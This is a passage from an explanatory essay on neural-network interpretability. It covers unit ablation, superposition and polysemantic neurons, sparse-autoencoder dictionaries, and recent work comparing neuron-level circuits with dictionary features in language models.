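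Morcos and colleagues found that setting a unit's activation to zero damaged their CIFAR-10 networks' performance less than setting it to its mean. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general. Zero did less damage in networks trained with dropout, particularly in the second layer, but the mean sometimes did less damage in networks trained with a penalty on large weights instead.

The dropout result makes sense because dropout sets units to zero during training, so the later layers have been trained to work with zeros. Many units are also usually at zero in networks that set negative activations to zero. The monarch unit, for example, is at zero for about 83% of pictures. Fixing such a unit at its mean would give the later layers a weak signal for every picture, whereas during training they received a strong signal for a few.

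DeepMind's choice to replace a unit's activation with zero was therefore reasonable for its networks, but zero isn't a neutral default for others. An experimenter can try several constants and report the smallest loss in performance, since any additional loss must come from the choice of constant. Retraining the later layers can further reduce the disturbance caused by the replacement, but the result then shows what the network could do without the unit rather than how the original network works.

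### How to read a small effect

A small loss of overall accuracy can hide larger losses in single classes, as it did for the bed unit, especially if other classes gain. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that deleting selective units made a network worse at the corresponding category and better at the others. The other categories can improve because a unit that provides evidence for cats sometimes does so when the image shows a dog, and without the unit the network stops making that mistake.

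If ablating a unit does little damage in any class, it is fair to conclude that the trained network can classify pictures like the test images without that unit, as long as all the others stay in place. An engineer who wanted a smaller network could delete it, but couldn't use the same evidence to delete every unit with a small effect. With a threshold of 0.4, ablating either unit in the cat and dog network has a small effect, but the network needs one of them.

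A small effect from removing a unit also doesn't count against a description of what the unit responds to. Both units are active for cats whether the threshold is 0.4 or 1.2, although removing one of them is harmless in one network and ruinous in the other. To show that a network can do without information about cats, a researcher would have to remove that information from every unit that carries it, including information spread over many units along a direction that doesn't align with any single unit.

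## Whether neurons or directions are the right units to study

Network Dissection labels single units, and DeepMind ablated single units. If a network stores its features along directions that mix many units, neither method measures the features themselves. Circuit researchers came to take this possibility more seriously, partly because they found neurons that no single phrase could describe.

The best-known example is 4e:55, a polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. When Olah and colleagues looked at images generated to activate it, they saw cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle feature linking them, such as headlights that look like eyes. Such neurons make weights hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections between meanings.

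Another circuit in InceptionV1 suggests why such neurons exist. In layer mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to car windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no clean car detector, and the information about cars goes to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from other things, so the mixing can't be due to an inability to tell cars from dogs.

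Olah and colleagues use the term "superposition" to describe how a layer stores more features than it has neurons by spreading features over shared neurons. They believe this frees neurons for more important tasks and works as long as the features that share neurons, such as cars and dogs, rarely appear together.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to store whether a picture contains a dog, a cat or a car. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be 1 if the dog, the cat and the car are present, and 0 if they aren't. The neurons' activations are

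$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 + x_3), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1 + x_3).$$

A dog activates only the first neuron, a cat only the second, and a car both. The next layer can recover the three features with

$$\text{dog} = \max(0, h_1 - h_2), \quad \text{cat} = \max(0, h_2 - h_1), \quad \text{car} = \max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 1).$$

| In the picture | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Dog score | Cat score | Car score |
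|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Interference is the effect of one feature on the score for another. When the picture contains only a dog, the sum $h_1 + h_2$ is 1, although there is no car. Subtracting 1 removes this interference. The dog also pushes the cat score to −1, which the network replaces with 0. Two neurons can therefore store all three features without error as long as only one is present. But a dog and a car together double the dog score, and a dog and a cat cancel out, so the network detects neither animal.

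Superposition therefore causes less interference when the features are rare. If each of the three features appears independently in 1% of pictures, about 1% of the pictures with at least one feature have more than one. If each appears in half of all pictures, that share rises to 57%.

### What superposition would mean for the earlier results

Ablating the first neuron in this example makes the network fail to detect dogs and misclassify cars as cats. If dogs, cats and cars are three equally common classes and never appear together, the neuron's average activations are 1, 0 and 1, which gives a class selectivity of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. In a layer with a separate neuron for each class, every neuron would have a selectivity of 1, but ablating one would affect only one class. A neuron that responds to several classes can therefore matter more to overall accuracy than one that responds to a single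 class.

A neuron that responds to only one feature also may not be the only neuron that carries it. If the network had a third neuron that responded only to cars, and the next layer added its activation to the car score, Network Dissection would correctly label it a car detector. But ablating it would do no harm, because the two mixed neurons would still carry the information. This would produce the pattern that Morcos and colleagues found, in which many highly selective units had almost no effect when ablated.

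Superposition would also change what a Network Dissection label means, because the method keeps only the best label for each unit. If a unit's mask exactly covers $k$ unrelated things of equal area, its IoU with each is $1/k$, which is above the 0.04 cut-off for up to 24 things. Real masks are less exact, so the limit would be lower in practice, but a unit labelled "dog" could easily have a second or third meaning.

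All of this is a reinterpretation, since neither paper tested for superposition. The rotation experiments of 2017 and 2018 compared units only with random directions. Superposition also isn't needed to explain the ablation results, since ordinary duplication, averaging over many classes and batch normalisation could each explain part of them.

### Superposition in trained toy networks

It is hard to prove that a real network uses superposition, because nobody has a list of its true features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided the problem by inventing the features. Olah, by then at the AI company Anthropic, was one of the main contributors.

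Each input in their data is a list of numbers that stand for features. A feature is zero with probability $S$, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list $x$ into a shorter one, $h = Wx$, and tries to reconstruct the original:

$$x' = \max(0,\; W^{T}Wx + b).$$

Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by each feature's assumed importance. The column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stores feature $i$, and the dot product $W_i \cdot W_j$ measures the interference between features $i$ and $j$.

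With five features and two hidden values, the network stored only the two most important features when features were never zero. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

If each of the pentagon's five directions has length 1, the interference depends only on the angles between them. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. When one feature has the value 1 and the rest are zero, the sums are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes the −0.81s. A bias of −0.31 removes the 0.31s, but it also lowers the correct value from 1 to 0.69. The network still learns this arrangement because ignoring three features would produce a larger error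 overall.

This first network doesn't have neurons in the relevant sense, because rotating its hidden values and adjusting the weights would leave its output unchanged. Elhage and colleagues then replaced negative hidden values with zero as well, which gives the axes a special role, or a "privileged basis". They trained networks with ten features and five neurons:

| Share of inputs in which each feature is present | How the best network stored the features |
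|---|---|
| About 50% or more | One feature in each of the five neurons |
| About 20% to 50% | The three most important features in their own neurons, the next three in the other two |
| About 5% to 8% | Eight features in five mixed neurons |

In the middle row, the two shared neurons use the same code as in the example with the dog, the cat and the car. The researchers trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss, though they say typical solutions were often similar.

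The results partly support both sides of the dispute. Clean neurons form even when no one trains the network to produce them, as Network Dissection suggests, but mixed ones form too, sometimes in the same layer. In a larger network, trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, many neurons responded mainly to one feature and more weakly to several others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, so anyone who looked only at its top examples would mistake it for a clean neuron, as DeepMind had warned.

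Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic results, but how far they apply to real networks is much less certain. Elhage and colleagues point out that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. Their account of superposition predicts this because complex features such as floppy ears are rarer than edges, but the pattern could have other causes.

The toy networks also leave open whether clean neurons matter more than mixed ones. In the larger network, the clean neurons tended to store the most important features, which would suggest that they matter more than average. But a mixed neuron stores many features, which together could matter more than one major feature. Elhage and colleagues cite Morcos and colleagues as sceptics about interpretable neurons but don't repeat the comparison of selectivity and importance. They list the importance of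 polysemantic neurons among their open questions.

### From neurons to sparse dictionaries

If features lie along unknown directions, researchers need a way to find them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for such directions in a small language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The model was a transformer, the standard design for language models, in which attention layers move information between positions in the text and MLP layers process each position separately. Its single MLP layer had 512 hidden units, which are the neurons at issue here. One of them responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

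The researchers had first tried to train models in which each neuron responded to a single feature. They limited how many neurons could be active at once, sometimes to just one, which rules out superposition. The neurons were still polysemantic, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose a text contains one of four equally common features, each of which determines the next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and has to guess among three tokens in the rest. Its average loss is

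$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82.$$

If the neuron is on for two features, the model is always left with two possible tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron therefore gives better predictions. Since training can favour polysemantic neurons even where superposition is impossible, finding them does not by itself prove superposition.

The researchers then left the model alone and trained a second network on its activations. This network, a sparse autoencoder, learns a "dictionary" of directions and describes each activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of a few of them:

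$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its activity, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total activity of the features, so most features have zero activity on any given token. The dictionary can have more directions than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on activations from 8 billion data points and mainly studied one with 4,096 features, eight for every neuron.

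One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training text. Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. The feature is far more selective than AlexNet's supposed monarch detector, although monarchs are about as rare among the pictures as Arabic script is in the text. The two networks are too different for a strict comparison, but the Arabic feature shows that a direction can be much more selective than some units whose top examples look convincing.

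The researchers also checked whether any single neuron would have done as well as the feature. They searched the top 20 examples for every neuron and found Arabic text in only one example, for one neuron. The neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. At least 27 neurons had a substantial weight in the feature's direction. Someone studying this model neuron by neuron would almost certainly have missed the feature.

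To test whether the feature affects the model's predictions, Bricken and colleagues ablated it by subtracting its contribution from the activations:

$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

If $d_i$ lies along a single neuron's axis and $f_i(x)$ is that neuron's activation, removing the feature is the same as setting the neuron to zero. In the example texts, removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters and better at predicting some punctuation. The feature therefore affects the model's predictions and doesn't only reflect a pattern in the data.

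This tests importance for one kind of text, as ablating the bed unit did for scenes. It doesn't compare clean and mixed directions over all texts, so it doesn't repeat the DeepMind experiment with features in place of neurons. The researchers also say that the features they examined this closely were "cherry-picked" because they were easy to analyse, though they argue elsewhere in the paper that the typical feature is interpretable too.

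Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary for a wider audience, puts the case against neurons more strongly, claiming that individual neurons "do not have consistent relationships to network behavior". This fits the neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text, but it is too sweeping as a general claim. Removing AlexNet's waterfall unit, for example, mainly affected related scenes, which is a consistent relationship.

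### Clean neurons in language models

Other evidence suggested that some neurons in language models correspond quite cleanly to single features. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to detect more than 100 features of text, such as its language or the tense of a verb, with each classifier using at most $k$ neurons. If a classifier does well with $k = 1$, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature.

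They scored classifiers on text they hadn't trained on, using the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms. It is closely related to Network Dissection's score. For the same set of hits, misses and false alarms,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}.$$

The results depended on depth. In early layers, features such as the phrase "social security" were spread over several neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. The researchers estimate from weight patterns that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether the text is Python code.

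Gurnee and colleagues say "seemingly" because they don't think current methods can prove that a neuron has only one meaning. A test set can always leave out the text that would reveal a second meaning. Even a probe that classifies perfectly can't show that the model uses the neuron.

### The return to neurons

By 2026, sparse dictionaries had become a dominant tool for studying language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects several objections to them from earlier work. A dictionary only approximates the activations, and nobody can interpret the error that remains. One feature may split into several narrower ones, or stop responding in cases that a more specific feature has taken over. Methods trained with labelled examples often do better at practical tasks.

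The Arabic feature has a mild form of the second problem. In several places it was inactive on the Arabic prefix for "the", where another feature for Arabic script was active instead. The feature can still be useful, but this means that dictionary features, like neurons, may not correspond one to one with the concepts people name.

Arora and colleagues, from the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, asked whether earlier work on circuits had compared neurons fairly with dictionary features. That work had often compared the features with the output of an MLP layer, where another set of weights has already mixed the neurons together, so the axes are no longer special. This is much like judging AlexNet's units after a rotation. The new study used the neurons' activations before this mixing.

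The main test was grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers used four types of sentence, with 300 pairs of examples per type to find the components that mattered and 40 to evaluate them. They estimated each component's effect on the answer, kept the ones with the largest effects and fixed the rest at their average activations. If $m$ is how much higher the model scores the right verb than the wrong one, then

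$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{all ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all ablated})}.$$

Completeness uses the same formula, except that researchers ablate the circuit and keep everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.6 with only the circuit kept and 0.4 with only the circuit ablated, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

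Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the layers' mixed outputs. They were somewhat larger than circuits of dictionary features when the researchers used their first method of estimating each component's effect. With a better method, neurons did as well as features, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. The comparison used an existing set of dictionaries for Llama, and tests on two Gemma models supported the same conclusion.

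This is good evidence that the neurons' poor reputation came partly from unfavourable comparisons, but weaker evidence that the neurons are interpretable, because a small circuit for one task can consist of neurons that do many other things in other texts. In the example with the dog, the cat and the car, the circuit for recognising cars has only two neurons, and both are polysemantic. The test also selects neurons for their effect on the answer rather than their selectivity, so it provides little evidence about whether selective neurons matter more than others.

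In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues studied what particular neurons do when the chat version of Llama answers questions. They used 50 questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers found 257 influential neurons for this question and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Changing the activations of one group at a time changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

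They then tested a single neuron from the group for saying a capital. Its description was the word "is" when it refers to state capitals. They multiplied the neuron's activation by values from 0 (ablation) to 2 (doubling). For most of the 50 questions, changing this multiplier could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

Like AlexNet's bed unit, the neuron has a plausible description, and changing it has an effect that fits the description. But the researchers chose it because it had the largest estimated effect in its group, and they didn't compare it with equally influential neurons that lack a clear description. The experiment shows that a selective neuron can matter a great deal to one kind of answer, but not that selective neurons usually do. The 23 neurons with the clearest descriptions are only 9% of the 257.

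Circuit size is another difficulty. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping neurons that work together. If these groups turn out to be the meaningful units, they will have moved partway back towards studying directions.

### Training networks to have clearer neurons

Researchers can also train a network whose neurons are easier to understand, instead of looking for better units in an existing one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't require. The remaining circuits often contained neurons that matched natural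 concepts, with a few connections that were easy to explain.

Limiting connections differs from Anthropic's earlier attempt, which limited how many neurons could be active at once. With fewer connections, a neuron cannot as easily serve many unrelated purposes, because each purpose needs its own connections. Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser improved interpretability but reduced capability. In a post on the Alignment Forum, they describe the models as "extremely expensive to train and deploy" and consider it unlikely that anyone will train the most advanced models this way.

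The results also provide little information about ordinary networks because, as in the experiments that penalised class selectivity, the models were trained differently. A clean neuron in a weight-sparse model is no evidence that a standard model's neurons are clean, though the researchers report preliminary work on using sparse models to explain existing ones.

Even within the sparse models, a small, readable circuit may be misleading. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replicates the main results on three language tasks and gives four lines of evidence that the circuits don't reflect how the full model works. The concern is reasonable because fixing neurons at their averages in effect changes the biases of the rest, which makes the pruned model a slightly different network. It may do the task well through a mechanism the full model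 hardly uses.

Good performance by the circuit alone therefore can't show that an explanation is right. The completeness test of Arora and colleagues is a useful second check because it measures whether the full model fails without the circuit. But neither test uses the neurons' descriptions, so a circuit can pass both even if some of its descriptions are wrong.
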